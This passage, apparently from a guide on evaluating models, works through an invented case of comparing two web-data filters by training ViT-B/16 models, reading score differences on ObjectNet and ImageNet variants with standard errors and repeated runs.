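An invented case shows how these points fit together. A team wants to sort the photographs that people upload when they sell household goods. It has an old and a new filter for the same web data, and will train a ViT-B/16 with each. Before training, the team takes five steps:

1. It chooses a primary test. ObjectNet is the closest public set, because its photographs show household objects in people's homes.
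2. It chooses supporting tests for ordinary photographs, hard photographs and drawings, and decides that none of them can overrule the primary test.
3. It fixes the class names, prompts and image cropping. Xing and colleagues, for example, use "This is an artistic rendering of" for ImageNet-R and "This is a sketch of a" for ImageNet-Sketch, but a photograph template for ImageNet, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. That is fair if both models receive the same prompts and the team reports them.
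4. It decides how large a difference would matter in practice, say one point.
5. It sets aside a labelled sample of its own photographs for a final check.

The first run with each filter gives these scores. The last column is the standard error from comparing the two models on the same images:

| Test set | Old filter | New filter | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.0% | 66.8% | +0.8 | 0.15 |
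| ImageNet-V2 | 58.6% | 59.3% | +0.7 | 0.35 |
| ObjectNet | 50.4% | 49.2% | −1.2 | 0.28 |
| ImageNet-A | 38.0% | 36.5% | −1.5 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0% | 75.5% | +1.5 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.0% | 52.5% | +2.5 | 0.16 |

The new filter scores higher on four of the six sets and is 0.5 points ahead on average. But those four sets support about two separate findings, that the new filter is better on ordinary photographs and that it is better on drawings. On ObjectNet, the team's chosen primary test, the old filter is 1.2 points ahead.

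The team can't trust that lead after only one run with each filter. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points on ObjectNet, the standard error of the difference is √(0.28² + 2 × 0.5²), or 0.76 points, so a gap of 1.2 points could easily be due to chance. If the team trains each model three times and the average gap stays at 1.2, the standard error falls to √(0.28² + 2 × 0.5²/3), or 0.50 points. The gap is then 2.4 standard errors and probably real.

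Next, the team looks for causes of the score differences that are unrelated to recognising household goods. It checks both training sets for near copies of the test images, counts how many drawings each filter kept, and finds out whether the new filter used ImageNet's images. If the new filter kept more drawings, that would explain its gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and the old filter would remain the better choice for this use.

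If the old filter also does better on the team's own photographs, the team should use it. If the team were building a search engine for illustrations, the same table would support choosing the new filter. A paper about data filters in general should report all six differences instead of the average, and should not name an overall winner.

The team should also declare no winner for its own use if the primary test is inconclusive. If the three runs had reduced the ObjectNet gap to 0.5 points, the 95% interval would run from about 1.5 points in favour of the old filter to 0.5 in favour of the new one. The team could then report that interval and use the filter that costs less to run.
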